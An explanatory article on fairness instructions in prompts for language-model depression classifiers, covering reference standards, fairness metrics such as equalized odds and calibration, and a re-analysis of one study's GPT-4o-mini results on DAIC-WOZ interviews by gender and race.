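# Fairness instructions in prompts for classifying mental-health conditions with language models

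## The task and the three kinds of prompt

Classifying a mental-health condition from text means labeling something a person has said or written, for example as "depressed" or "not depressed." A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text, can do this when given a prompt. The prompt contains the person's words, the question and the form the answer should take. Because these classifiers can make more mistakes about one group of people than about another, some developers add a sentence, called a fairness instruction, to tell the model to treat people equally, avoid stereotypes or ignore identity.

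The text may be an interview transcript, a social media post or a clinical vignette (a short written description of a patient). Vignettes are convenient for research on bias because a researcher can change the patient's race or gender and nothing else. Real text is more often informal. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 201 studies published from 2019 to 2024. Of these, 133 used posts from social media or forums, 62 used material from clinical or semi-clinical encounters, and 10 used health records.

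In 146 of those studies, the output was yes or no. Others asked for a severity grade or a predicted questionnaire score. A yes-or-no answer depends on an implicit threshold for how much evidence is enough, and the person who built the classifier can shift that threshold only by rewording the prompt. Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Detection at the Point of Care*, instead asked their model for a number between 0 and 1 and chose the cutoff themselves afterwards.

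### Reference standards

To score a classifier, a researcher compares its labels with a reference standard, which is some other record of who has the condition. This might be a questionnaire score, a clinician's diagnosis or a tag from an annotator who read the text. The standard is often weak. Only 64 of the 201 studies in the review by Bleuze and colleagues named a standard psychiatric tool or classification, and 17 specified that trained clinicians had supplied the labels. In one popular Reddit collection, people are labelled as depressed if they wrote that they had been diagnosed, and most of the comparison group comes from random users. Hanafi, Saad and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses*, avoided such data because no human had checked whether a given post or user showed signs of a disorder. They preferred tags from experts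 or people trained by experts, though even a careful tag records how a post reads to someone else.

The usual standard for interviews is the PHQ-8, an eight-item Patient Health Questionnaire that people fill in about themselves. *Explainable Depression Detection in Clinical Interviews with Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) lists the items as loss of interest, low mood, disturbed sleep, fatigue, poor appetite, feelings of failure, lack of concentration and reduced movement. Respondents rate how often each problem has bothered them in the last two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the maximum score is 24. Researchers conventionally count a score of 10 or more as depressed. The longer PHQ-9 adds a question about suicidal thoughts.

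A score of 10 is not a diagnosis. In *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*, Köse, Petzold and colleagues (2025) explain that a trained interviewer weighs the symptoms, applies clinical judgment and rules out other explanations, while a questionnaire cannot separate symptoms of major depression from those of another illness. For example, someone recovering from surgery who sleeps badly, feels tired and has no appetite nearly every day scores nine points, and a few days of poor concentration bring the total to 10, even without low mood.

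When depression is uncommon, a screening questionnaire can flag more people without it than with it. Köse and colleagues cite a large meta-analysis in which a PHQ-9 cutoff of 10 caught 85% of people with major depression and cleared 85% of people without it. Suppose 84 in 1,000 adults have the disorder, close to the US estimate they quote. The questionnaire would flag about 71 of them, along with about 137 of the other 916. Apparent prevalence would be 21%, two and a half times the true figure, and only about a third of the people flagged would have the disorder.

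These accuracy figures do not fully apply to the general population. In the US survey that Köse and colleagues analyzed, 788 of 8,301 respondents (9.5%) scored 10 or more. If the questionnaire had wrongly flagged 15% of healthy people, false positives alone should have exceeded that total, so its false-positive rate must have been lower there than in the diagnostic studies. The cutoff of 10 is also a convention. Across 100 studies, *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* found best-performing cutoffs from 3 to 18, with a median of 10.

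Some researchers use a stronger standard, such as the structured diagnostic interviews that participants completed in *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026), a study of psychiatric screening with language models. When the standard is the PHQ-8, "accuracy" means how well a classifier predicts people's answers on a questionnaire. If members of one group tend to under-report their symptoms, a classifier can match their answers perfectly and still miss people in that group who have the condition.

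Much of the interview research, including the comparison of the three prompts, uses one dataset, DAIC-WOZ. It is part of the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus, which Gratch, Artstein and colleagues introduced in *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews* (2014). "WOZ" stands for "Wizard of Oz", because participants talked to an animated interviewer, Ellie, that a person in another room controlled. The dataset has 189 sessions averaging 16 minutes, and only academics and other non-profit researchers may have it, according to the *DAIC-WOZ Database* page of USC ICT, the institute that distributes it. The interviewees in the wider corpus were US veterans and volunteers who answered online advertisements in California.

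The dataset is small once it is divided by group. *Toward Knowledge-Driven Speech-Based Models of Depression* (2022) used only the 142 interviews with available labels, 42 of them with depressed participants. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) reports 186 participants: 23 women with depression and 62 without, and 19 men with depression and 82 without. Only 3 of its 28 Hispanic participants had depression, so one changed answer moves the detection rate for that group by 33 percentage points.

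### The wording of the three prompts

Junias and colleagues gave these transcripts to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. They wrote three prompts, each containing the one before it. Their template table gives the opening of the first and describes the rest.

| Prompt | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Unguided | "You are an expert mental health assistant trained to detect signs of depression." Then come one or more labeled conversations and the one to classify. The model must answer 1 (depressed) or 0 (not depressed) "based solely on the conversation's language." |
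| Guided | The unguided prompt plus five linguistic cues: first-person singular pronouns ("I," "me," "my"); negative emotion words; verbosity and repetition; abstract or descriptive style as against analytical or concrete style; a preference for past or continuous tense. |
| Ethically framed | The guided prompt plus a fairness instruction: treat individuals equally regardless of socioeconomic status, gender, race, disability or other protected characteristics; "avoid stereotypes"; base predictions "only on linguistic and behavioral cues." |

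A protected characteristic is an attribute, such as race or religion, that must not be a basis for unequal treatment. The unguided prompt still assigns the model an expert role and limits it to language. The cue list gives no quantities. It mentions "I" and "me", for example, but not how many are too many, so the model has to use its own standard for normal speech.

The last clause of the fairness instruction directs the model back to the cues. If a cue indicates depression better in some groups than in others, a model can apply the list identically to everyone and still misjudge one group more often. Junias and colleagues themselves cite research in which the link between first-person pronouns and depression depended on race. They also did not include a fourth prompt with the fairness instruction and no cues, so a difference between the unguided and the ethically framed prompt could come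 from either the cues or the fairness instruction. With the fairness instruction, the gap in detection between women and men was smaller, but there was no consistent change by race.

All three were N-shot prompts, which include N labeled examples before the case to classify. A zero-shot prompt has no examples. Junias and colleagues used one, three and five examples, and repeated each set-up 20 times with different random draws. *Mental-LLM* (2023), an evaluation of several models on social media posts, explains that the examples do not change the model's parameters. The model's maximum input length limits how many whole interviews can serve as examples.

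The choice of people in the examples can affect the model's predictions. If every depressed example is a woman and every other example is a man, gender predicts the label as well as anything the speakers said, and the model may rely on it. Junias and colleagues therefore balanced their examples by gender and race. A short prompt limits this balancing because each example shows only one person with one label. Covering both labels for both genders takes at least four examples, and covering both labels for three racial or ethnic groups takes at least six, which is more than any of their prompts contained. With fewer examples, the groups can be balanced only on average across repeated draws.

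### From word counts to prompts

Early systems detected these cues by counting words in categories such as pronouns or sadness, often with a dictionary program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), and passed the counts to a simple statistical classifier. After 2018, researchers turned to BERT and its relatives, networks that represent a word in its context. One of these, MentalRoBERTa, has extra training on Reddit posts about mental health. Before using it, a developer fine-tunes it by adjusting its weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) on labeled cases. BERT itself appears in 124 of the 201 studies that Bleuze and colleagues reviewed, and GPT-4 in only 10.

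Fine-tuned models were at first more accurate than prompted ones. In *Mental-LLM*, fine-tuned versions of two smaller models beat the best prompts for GPT-3.5 by 10.9% and for GPT-4 by 4.8% on balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracy on people with the condition and its accuracy on people without it. More recently, Chen and colleagues tested several methods on recordings of 1,108 primary care visits, using a PHQ-9 score of 10 as the threshold for depression. They measured how often each method ranked a depressed patient above one who was not depressed. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model prompted without examples, did so 77% of the time. A simple classifier using word counts came close at 74%, and ModernBERT, a fine-tuned network, reached 66%.

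Convenience is the stronger argument for prompting, and it applies to fairness too. To reduce bias in MentalRoBERTa, Junias and colleagues changed the training objective to focus on whichever group the model performed worst on. That requires labeled interviews, a record of each participant's group and access to the model's weights. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't access the weights, and a clinic may have no labeled interviews. Anyone can add a sentence to a prompt, but finding out whether it worked still requires labeled cases from every group.

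Small changes in wording can have large effects. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) applied 880 combinations of model, wording and scoring method to the 189 interviews. An instruction to rate only the symptoms a participant had explicitly reported lowered the median share of people flagged by 27 percentage points. But that instruction changed the rule for rating, and a request to be fair gives the model no comparable rule.

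### Who would use a classifier, and what its errors cost

For primary care, Chen and colleagues propose software that listens to the visit and alerts the doctor. They cite an estimate that primary care doctors recognize about half of the patients who have depression. For drug trials, *The MADRS Pipeline* (2026) describes a system that estimates the severity of each symptom from a recorded interview, to support the clinician who gives the rating. Other researchers have proposed tools for therapists, for online moderators and for tracking mental health across social media.

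A missed case can leave someone without treatment that would have helped, and severe depression raises the risk of suicide. A false flag does less harm in a clinic, where it leads to a further questionnaire or conversation, but it still takes up a clinician's time and may distress a patient whose community stigmatizes mental illness. On a social media platform, the person flagged may never have agreed to any assessment. At the cutoff Chen and colleagues reported, GPT-OSS missed about 66 of the 253 depressed patients and wrongly flagged about 283 of the other 855. These error rates are tolerable if a flag only leads to further questions, but much too high for a diagnosis.

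Classifiers that rank people about equally well can still make different kinds of errors. Lin compared typical configurations of two small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, that ranked participants almost equally well. Of every 100 participants, 30 had screened positive on the PHQ-8. Qwen flagged 24 people and missed 14 of those 30, while Mistral flagged 80 and missed one. A clinic that replaced Qwen with Mistral would go from missing nearly half of its positive screens to flagging 51 of the 70 people who had screened negative.

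Most published studies give readers no way to tell how such errors differ between groups. Bleuze and colleagues reviewed 201 studies and found that 164 (81.6%) mentioned some theme related to bias or clinical usefulness. The most common theme, discussed in 60 studies, was class imbalance, which means having many more examples of one label than of the other. Thirteen studies mentioned bias within the model, and five (2.5%) raised fairness between groups. Only 43 (21.4%) reported any demographic information about the people in their data. Sex or gender appeared in 32, and race, ethnicity or cultural background in 11. None of the 201 studies described a rigorous validation in a realistic clinical setting. The review stops at the end of 2024, so it mostly predates work on fairness instructions, and only one reviewer extracted the data.

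## Choosing a measure of disparity

Before anyone can judge whether a fairness instruction worked, they have to decide which difference between groups it should reduce. A classifier may miss depression, or wrongly flag people who are well, more often in one group than in another. Changing the prompt can narrow one of these differences and widen the other.

### From counts to rates

A yes-or-no label has four possible results, depending on what the reference standard shows:

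| | Model flags the person | Model does not flag the person |
|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Does not have it | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

Four rates come from these counts:

- True positive rate (TPR) = TP / (TP + FN). This is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags. When it is low, people go undetected and may get no treatment.
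- False positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN). This is the share of people without the condition whom the model flags. When it is high, people who are well face needless assessment, worry or stigma.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP). This is the share of flags that are right. When it is low, clinicians spend time on false alarms and may start to ignore the flags.
- Balanced accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2. It tracks no single harm, but it shows whether the classifier does better than chance, which scores 0.5.

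Medical papers usually call TPR "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value" (PPV). Balanced accuracy is more informative than plain accuracy when most people are well. If 19 of 82 people are depressed, a model that flags nobody has an accuracy of 77% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

Suppose a classifier has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.30 in each of two groups, A and B, and depression is more common in group A.

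| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 62 | 82 |
| Depressed | 23 (37%) | 19 (23%) |
| True positives (average) | 18.4 | 15.2 |
| False positives (average) | 11.7 | 18.9 |
| Precision | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The error rates are the same in both groups, but about six in ten flags are correct in group A and fewer than half are correct in group B. This is because group B has fewer depressed people and more well people who could be flagged by mistake.

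These group sizes come from the women and men in the DAIC-WOZ interviews. Junias and colleagues describe 62 and 82 as the numbers of women and men *without* depression, but their results fit only if those are the group totals. For women, one of their prompts had a TPR of 0.81 and a balanced accuracy of 0.79, which implies an FPR of 0.23. Precision would then be 0.67, as they report, if 39 of 62 women were not depressed, but 0.57 if 62 were not depressed.

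### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined two criteria that researchers now use widely. Equalized odds holds when, among people who have the condition, the chance of a flag is the same in every group, and the same is true among people who do not have it:

P(flag | depressed, group A) = P(flag | depressed, group B)

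P(flag | not depressed, group A) = P(flag | not depressed, group B)

Equalized odds requires the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) to each be the same across groups. Equal opportunity requires this only of the TPR. The classifier in the worked example satisfies both criteria.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity with desirable outcomes in mind, such as repaying a loan, where a positive prediction gets the applicant the money. A depression flag may be welcome or unwelcome. In a clinic where it leads to an offer of help, the main harm is going undetected, which equal opportunity captures. If an employer or a social media platform acts on the flag, a false one can do real damage, and a classifier can satisfy equal opportunity even when most of that damage falls on one group. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* treats choosing a metric as a policy decision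 that depends on the setting.

A third criterion, demographic parity, requires the model to flag the same share of every group, which suits this task badly. A perfect classifier would flag 37% of group A and 23% of group B. To equalize those shares, it would have to miss depressed people in A or wrongly flag well people in B. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that clinicians have no reason to want equal rates of predicted illness when prevalence differs.

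Rates in a real sample are never exactly equal, so researchers report the size of the gap. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, uses the larger of the two gaps:

Equalized odds difference = max(|TPR in A − TPR in B|, |FPR in A − FPR in B|)

With more than two groups, comparing one group with everyone else can hide a gap. Suppose TPR is 0.70 for white patients, 0.90 for Black patients and 0.50 for Hispanic patients, and the last two groups contain equal numbers of depressed people. Their combined TPR is 0.70, so comparing white patients with all others shows no difference. Checking one characteristic at a time can also hide a gap. Grazioso and colleagues explain that a classifier can look fair by gender and by race and still do badly for Black women.

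Unequal error rates do not prove that a model has learned a prejudice. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) worked out when a predictor should have equal rates across groups. If the condition looks the same in both groups and differs only in how common it is, any model that does not use group membership will have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. If the condition shows itself differently in each group, even the best possible predictor can have unequal rates. Interviews are probably closer to the second case, since the link between first-person pronouns and depression seems to depend on race. The gap still harms the people the model misses, but the remedy may be better evidence about how people in that group express depression, which an instruction to be fair does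 not supply.

### Calibration, and why the criteria conflict

Calibration concerns how a clinician should interpret a result. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) calls a score well calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to have the outcome, whichever group they belong to. If 70% of the women who score 0.8 are depressed but only 40% of the men with that score are, a clinician who treats both groups alike will over-treat men or under-treat women.

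For a model that answers only yes or no, calibration implies equal precision, which Chouldechova calls predictive parity. For a model that gives a number, an auditor can sort the scores into bins and compare the average score in each bin with the share of people who turned out to have the condition. *KAISEN* averages these differences within each group, giving more weight to fuller bins:

Expected calibration error = sum over bins of (people in bin / people in group) × |share with the condition − average score|

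Chouldechova's main result is that equal precision and equal error rates are incompatible when prevalence differs. The proof takes a few lines. Let p be the prevalence in a group of N people. The model produces TPR × p × N true positives and FPR × (1 − p) × N false positives. The ratio of false to true positives is also (1 − PPV) / PPV, by the definition of precision. Setting the two expressions for that ratio equal and rearranging gives

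FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and true positive rate (TPR) but different prevalence (p), their false positive rates (FPRs) must differ. The only exception for a useful classifier is when it makes no false positives.

In the worked example, suppose a developer wants a precision of 0.61 in both groups and keeps TPR at 0.80. The FPR in group B would then have to fall from 0.30 to about 0.15, so people in group A who are well would be twice as likely as those in group B to be falsely flagged. Rewording the prompt can't remove this conflict between equal precision and equal FPR, because it follows from the arithmetic.

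The result grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct, because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, so a high-risk rating that was equally accurate for both groups had to produce different error rates.

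A developer therefore has to decide whether equal precision or equal TPR matters more. Equal TPR is the better priority for a screening tool whose flags only lead to further questions, provided that clinicians know the precision in each group. With such a tool, unequal precision mostly takes up clinicians' time, while an unequal TPR leaves more people in one group without care.

### Gaps that close for the wrong reason

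A model that flags everyone has a TPR and an FPR of 1 in every group. Its TPR gap is therefore zero, and it also satisfies equalized odds, as Hardt and colleagues acknowledge any constant prediction does. But the model is useless for classification, with a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

When Junias and colleagues retrained MentalRoBERTa with a penalty for differences between racial groups, the true positive rate rose to between 0.98 and 1.00 in all three groups, which nearly eliminated the gap. But balanced accuracy was only about 0.57. Together, these figures imply that the model flagged roughly 84% of the people who were not depressed.

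Prompting can have the same effect. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five language models rate the urgency of emergency patients on a five-level scale. When prompted to reason step by step, Gemini-3-Flash put 93% of patients in the most urgent level. The shares of women and men with a high-urgency rating then differed by only 0.2 percentage points, but the model's agreement with human triage had fallen almost to zero.

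A gap can also close because the model gets worse for the group it performed better on. If TPR falls from 0.85 to 0.75 for women and stays at 0.75 for men, the gap disappears without any improvement for either group. For these reasons, a gap means little without each group's TPR, FPR and balanced accuracy.

### Counterfactual pairs and the flip rate

Demographic parity compares only the model's flags. The other measures so far depend on the reference standard, which may itself be unfair. *Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments* points out that clinicians diagnose African Americans with psychotic disorders disproportionately often, even in structured interviews. A classifier that copied such diagnoses perfectly would still satisfy equalized odds.

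The counterfactual flip rate needs no reference standard. A researcher writes two versions of each case that differ only in the person's identity, and counts how often the model's answer changes:

Flip rate = pairs with different answers / all pairs

It tracks a different harm, which is that two people with the same symptoms get different answers because of who they are.

The idea comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. They call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. In symbols, for someone in group a with observed features x, and for any other group a′ and any prediction y,

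P(Ŷ under a = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ under a′ = y | x, a)

Here Ŷ is the prediction. "Under a′" means changing the person's group and then recalculating everything that group membership influences, while keeping the rest of the person's background fixed. This requires a causal model of what group membership affects.

A text swap is much simpler. If a researcher changes "woman" to "man" in a transcript, every other word stays the same, although a man with the same illness might have described it differently. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, therefore say that the swap tests the model's sensitivity to the descriptor and is not a true causal counterfactual. A low flip rate shows that the model mostly ignores the descriptor, but not that it accounts for how each group talks about depression. Even a model that flags everyone has a flip rate of zero.

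The flip rate also does not show which group the changes disadvantage. Young and Matthews gave their models 9,346 pairs of cases that differed in the patient's gender and first name. With the basic prompt, the ratings from DeepSeek-V3.1 and Mistral-Small-3.2 changed about equally often, in 12.0% and 12.7% of pairs. But DeepSeek rated the female version as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the male version. Mistral's ratio was 0.92, which was not statistically distinguishable from 1.

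Calibration did not reveal the problem with DeepSeek. At each urgency level, the shares of women and men later admitted to the hospital differed by at most 1.3 percentage points, one of the two smallest gaps among the five models. Reports of a flip rate should therefore also give the direction of the flips and the noise floor, which is how often a model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same.

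### Conflicting uses of "EO"

Two of the main papers on fairness prompts for mental health both report a score called "EO", for equalized odds, and the scores run in opposite directions. Junias and colleagues define theirs as

EO = 1 − |TPR in one group − TPR in the other|

A higher score is fairer, and 1 is perfect. The paper cites Hardt and colleagues for equalized odds, but its formula omits the false positive rate, so the score measures equal opportunity instead.

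In *Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report how much error rates vary between groups, so a lower score is fairer. For characteristics with several categories, such as race or religion, they calculate the standard deviations of TPR and FPR. They give no formula in their metrics section for combining the two into the single percentage in their results. GPT-4's score of about 10% on a dataset of emails from cancer patients was among their fairer results, but on Junias and colleagues' scale, a score of 0.10 would mean a TPR gap of 90 percentage points.

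*Detecting cognitive impairment and psychological well-being among older adults* uses the equalized odds ratio from the software library Fairlearn. By default, Fairlearn divides the lowest group's rate by the highest group's, once for TPR and once for FPR, and keeps the smaller result. Kusner and colleagues use "EO" for equality of opportunity. The table applies four of these definitions to an imaginary classifier with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.30 for women, and a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.10 for men.

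| Used by | Definition | Score | Fairest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junias and colleagues | 1 minus the TPR gap | 0.90 | 1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Standard deviation across groups | 0.05 for TPR, 0.10 for FPR | 0 |
| *KAISEN*, Young and Matthews | Larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap | 0.20 | 0 |
| *Detecting cognitive impairment and psychological well-being among older adults* | Smaller of the TPR ratio and the FPR ratio | 0.33 | 1 |

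The classifier looks nearly fair by the first definition but very unfair by the last, because women who are well get three times as many false flags as men who are well. It is better to compare papers using each group's TPR and FPR, where they are available.

### What to report

A developer should choose the measure that will decide success before running the comparison. With several measures available, one of them will often improve by chance. Young and Matthews, for example, fixed an acceptable equalized odds gap of less than 0.05 in advance. Whatever the choice, a report on a classifier should include at least these figures:

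- The four counts for each group, because readers can then calculate any rate they need. The counts also show how little data a rate may rest on. For TPR, what matters is the number of people with the condition in the smaller group.
- TPR for each group, because it shows who goes undetected and whether a gap closed through improvement or decline.
- FPR for each group, because it shows who bears the false alarms and exposes a model that flags nearly everyone.
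- Balanced accuracy for each group, because a fairness gain is worth little if the classifier no longer separates people who are depressed from people who are not.
- Precision and prevalence for each group, because clinicians need to know how far to trust a flag. Precision must be recalculated for the population where the tool will run. At a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.30, it is 0.61 in group A but would be only 0.20 among adults of whom 8.4% are depressed.
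- A confidence interval for each gap, because a difference between small groups may be chance. Free software such as *Fairmetrics* (2025), a package for the statistics language R, calculates these intervals.
- Calibration for each group, if the model gives a numerical score, because a cutoff that suits one group may not suit another.
- The flip rate with its direction and the noise floor, if the test uses counterfactual pairs, because the rate alone does not show who is worse off or how many of the changes are random.

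## The three prompts compared on depression interviews

Junias and colleagues ran the main published comparison of the unguided, guided and ethically framed prompts. They concluded that the ethically framed prompt reduced gender bias when it contained one labeled example, and that no prompt consistently reduced the differences by race. The gender result is weak because it rests on a change of 0.04 in the gap between women's and men's true positive rates (TPR), and a different answer for one participant would change that gap by about as much. The gap in false positive rates (FPR) hardly changed.

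### Set-up and missing error rates

Each of the three prompts had versions with one, three and five example interviews, making nine set-ups. The published results for each group are averages over 20 runs of a set-up.

Junias and colleagues published TPR, precision and balanced accuracy for women and men, but not FPR or the four counts. A reader can recover FPR from two of the published figures:

FPR = 1 + TPR − 2 × balanced accuracy

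Because the published figures have only two decimals, each derived rate could be off by about 0.015 in either direction.

### Results with one example

| Prompt | Group | TPR | FPR (derived) | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | Women | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| | Men | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Guided | Women | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| | Men | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
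| Ethically framed | Women | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| | Men | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.70 |

With the unguided prompt, GPT-4o-mini made both kinds of error more often for men. It missed 26% of the depressed men and 19% of the depressed women. Among people without depression, it wrongly flagged about 36% of the men and 23% of the women.

The paper's fairness score measures only the TPR gap, which fell from 0.07 with the unguided prompt to 0.05 with the guided one and 0.03 with the ethically framed one. The FPR gap was larger under every prompt, at about 0.13, 0.11 and 0.11, and rounding alone could explain its small drop. The equalized odds difference takes the larger of the two gaps, so it would show no benefit from adding the fairness instruction to the cue list.

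The guided and ethically framed prompts differ only in the fairness instruction. Adding it lowered TPR for both groups, from 0.85 to 0.81 for women and from 0.80 to 0.78 for men. The gap narrowed because the model missed more depressed people, and most of the additional people it missed were women. Comparing only the first and last prompts makes the gain look better than it was, because women's TPR was 0.81 under both while men's rose from 0.74 to 0.78, but the cue list could account for that rise.

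FPR also fell slightly in both groups. This pattern would fit a slightly higher threshold for flagging anyone, rather than more similar treatment of women and men.

### Results with three and five examples

Each cell in this table gives the figure for women, then for men. The last column is the paper's own score, 1 minus the TPR gap, where 1 is the fairest result.

| Examples | Prompt | TPR | FPR (derived) | Balanced accuracy | Fairness score |
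|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Unguided | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.19 / 0.35 | 0.76 / 0.69 | 0.98 |
| 3 | Guided | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.23 / 0.35 | 0.77 / 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 3 | Ethically framed | 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.22 / 0.38 | 0.77 / 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 5 | Unguided | 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.25 / 0.39 | 0.77 / 0.69 | 0.98 |
| 5 | Guided | 0.92 / 0.87 | 0.54 / 0.61 | 0.69 / 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 5 | Ethically framed | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.49 / 0.58 | 0.69 / 0.65 | 0.99 |

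Junias and colleagues suggest that adding examples could reduce bias without any special instruction, because the gender gap in TPR was small at three and five examples with all three prompts. But with the unguided prompt, the gap shrank at three examples because the model detected fewer of the depressed women. Women's TPR fell from 0.81 to 0.71, so the model missed about two more of the 23 depressed women, while men's TPR barely changed. The gender gap in FPR grew from about 0.13 to 0.16.

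The ethically framed prompt with three examples had a perfect fairness score, but in the same runs the model wrongly flagged about 38% of men without depression and 22% of women without it. If a flag led to a phone call or a note in a medical record, these men would be much more likely than these women to receive one by mistake.

With five examples, the cue list had a much larger effect. Adding it to the unguided prompt raised men's TPR from 0.77 to 0.87 and women's from 0.79 to 0.92, but it also raised FPR from about 0.39 to 0.61 for men and from about 0.25 to 0.54 for women. In a sample of 62 women, 23 of them depressed, and 82 men, 19 of them depressed, the cue list would add about 30 flags, roughly 5 correct and 25 wrong. The model found more depressed people because it flagged about two-thirds of everyone, up from just under half.

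The cue list did little to help the model tell depressed people from others, regardless of the number of examples. Balanced accuracy rose by at most 0.01 in either group, and with five examples it fell by 0.06 for men and 0.08 for women. The standard deviation of balanced accuracy across runs of the guided prompt also rose, from 0.02 to 0.03 with one example to 0.07 to 0.09 with five, so the results depended more on which interviews served as examples. Adding the fairness instruction did not fix these problems, and the false positive rate stayed near 0.58 for men and 0.49 for women.

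One point in favor of the fairness instruction is that the TPR gap narrowed at every number of examples when Junias and colleagues added it to the guided prompt: from 0.05 to 0.03, from 0.02 to zero, and from 0.05 to 0.01. The consistent direction is more persuasive than any one of these changes, but the three comparisons are not independent because they used the same model and largely the same people. Women's TPR fell each time, by 0.01 to 0.05, while men's rose by no more than 0.01.

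### Results by race and ethnicity

Junias and colleagues compared African American and Hispanic participants with white participants. Each cell below gives balanced accuracy, then the fairness score for the comparison with white participants in brackets.

| Examples | Prompt | African American | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unguided | 0.84 (0.74) | 0.69 (0.87) | 0.66 |
| 1 | Guided | 0.84 (0.76) | 0.68 (0.90) | 0.67 |
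| 1 | Ethically framed | 0.84 (0.74) | 0.68 (0.87) | 0.65 |
| 3 | Unguided | 0.81 (0.73) | 0.69 (0.88) | 0.64 |
| 3 | Guided | 0.82 (0.75) | 0.68 (0.92) | 0.67 |
| 3 | Ethically framed | 0.81 (0.78) | 0.67 (0.96) | 0.67 |
| 5 | Unguided | 0.81 (0.80) | 0.63 (0.99) | 0.67 |
| 5 | Guided | 0.74 (0.85) | 0.59 (0.96) | 0.62 |
| 5 | Ethically framed | 0.74 (0.86) | 0.62 (1.00) | 0.62 |

The gap between African American and white participants was much larger than the gender gap. With one example and the unguided prompt, the two groups' TPRs differed by 0.26, and the ethically framed prompt did not change this difference.

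The fairness score does not show which group was worse off, and the paper's table by race does not list TPR. Judging by the balanced accuracy figures, the model probably caught a larger share of the depressed African American participants than of the depressed white participants. For the opposite to be true, it would have had to wrongly flag at least 60% of the white participants who were well, a far higher share than it wrongly flagged among either women or men.

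The fairness instruction gave its best results with three examples. From the unguided to the ethically framed prompt, the score rose from 0.73 to 0.78 for African American participants and from 0.88 to 0.96 for Hispanic participants, while balanced accuracy stayed roughly the same. With one example, there was no such gain. The Hispanic figures are also based on three depressed people, so a change of 0.08 in their TPR equals about a quarter of one person, averaged over 20 runs.

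The fairness scores with five examples are the highest in the table for both comparisons, but balanced accuracy is lower. For African American participants, going from one example to five raised the ethically framed prompt's fairness score from 0.74 to 0.86 and lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.84 to 0.74. For Hispanic participants, the perfect score of 1.00 came with a balanced accuracy of 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The likely cause is the over-flagging seen in the results by gender, which shrinks TPR gaps.

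### How many people the results rest on

The published results suggest that the paper's counts of 62 women and 82 men include everyone in each group, not just people without depression. In all nine set-ups, solving Chouldechova's formula for prevalence gives 36% to 38% for women and 21% to 24% for men. If 23 of 62 women and 19 of 82 men had depression, the prevalence would be 37% and 23%. If 62 and 82 counted only people without depression, it would be 27% and 19%.

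The first reading is an inference, but other evidence supports it. The paper gives its counts by race in the same format, and if the second number in each pair excluded people with depression, the three groups would contain 190 people, but the whole dataset has only 189. Junias and colleagues also write that 3 of 28 Hispanic participants had depression, so 28 is the total for that group.

*Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 24 depressed women out of 63 and 19 depressed men out of 79 in the training and development parts of DAIC-WOZ. These shares are close to those that the precision figures imply. The file for the official test set lists only each participant's ID and gender, according to the documentation, USC ICT's *DAIC-WOZ Depression Database*. Perhaps Junias and colleagues scored the model on the people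 with available labels and counted the others as not depressed when they described the data. That would explain why their paper's gender counts, read as presented, add up to the 186 participants it reports. Under either explanation, the TPRs come from about 23 depressed women and 19 depressed men.

Changing the classification of one person with depression then shifts TPR by 0.04 for women or 0.05 for men. The reported TPR gap is 0.03 with the ethically framed prompt instead of 0.07, a difference no larger than one such change could produce.

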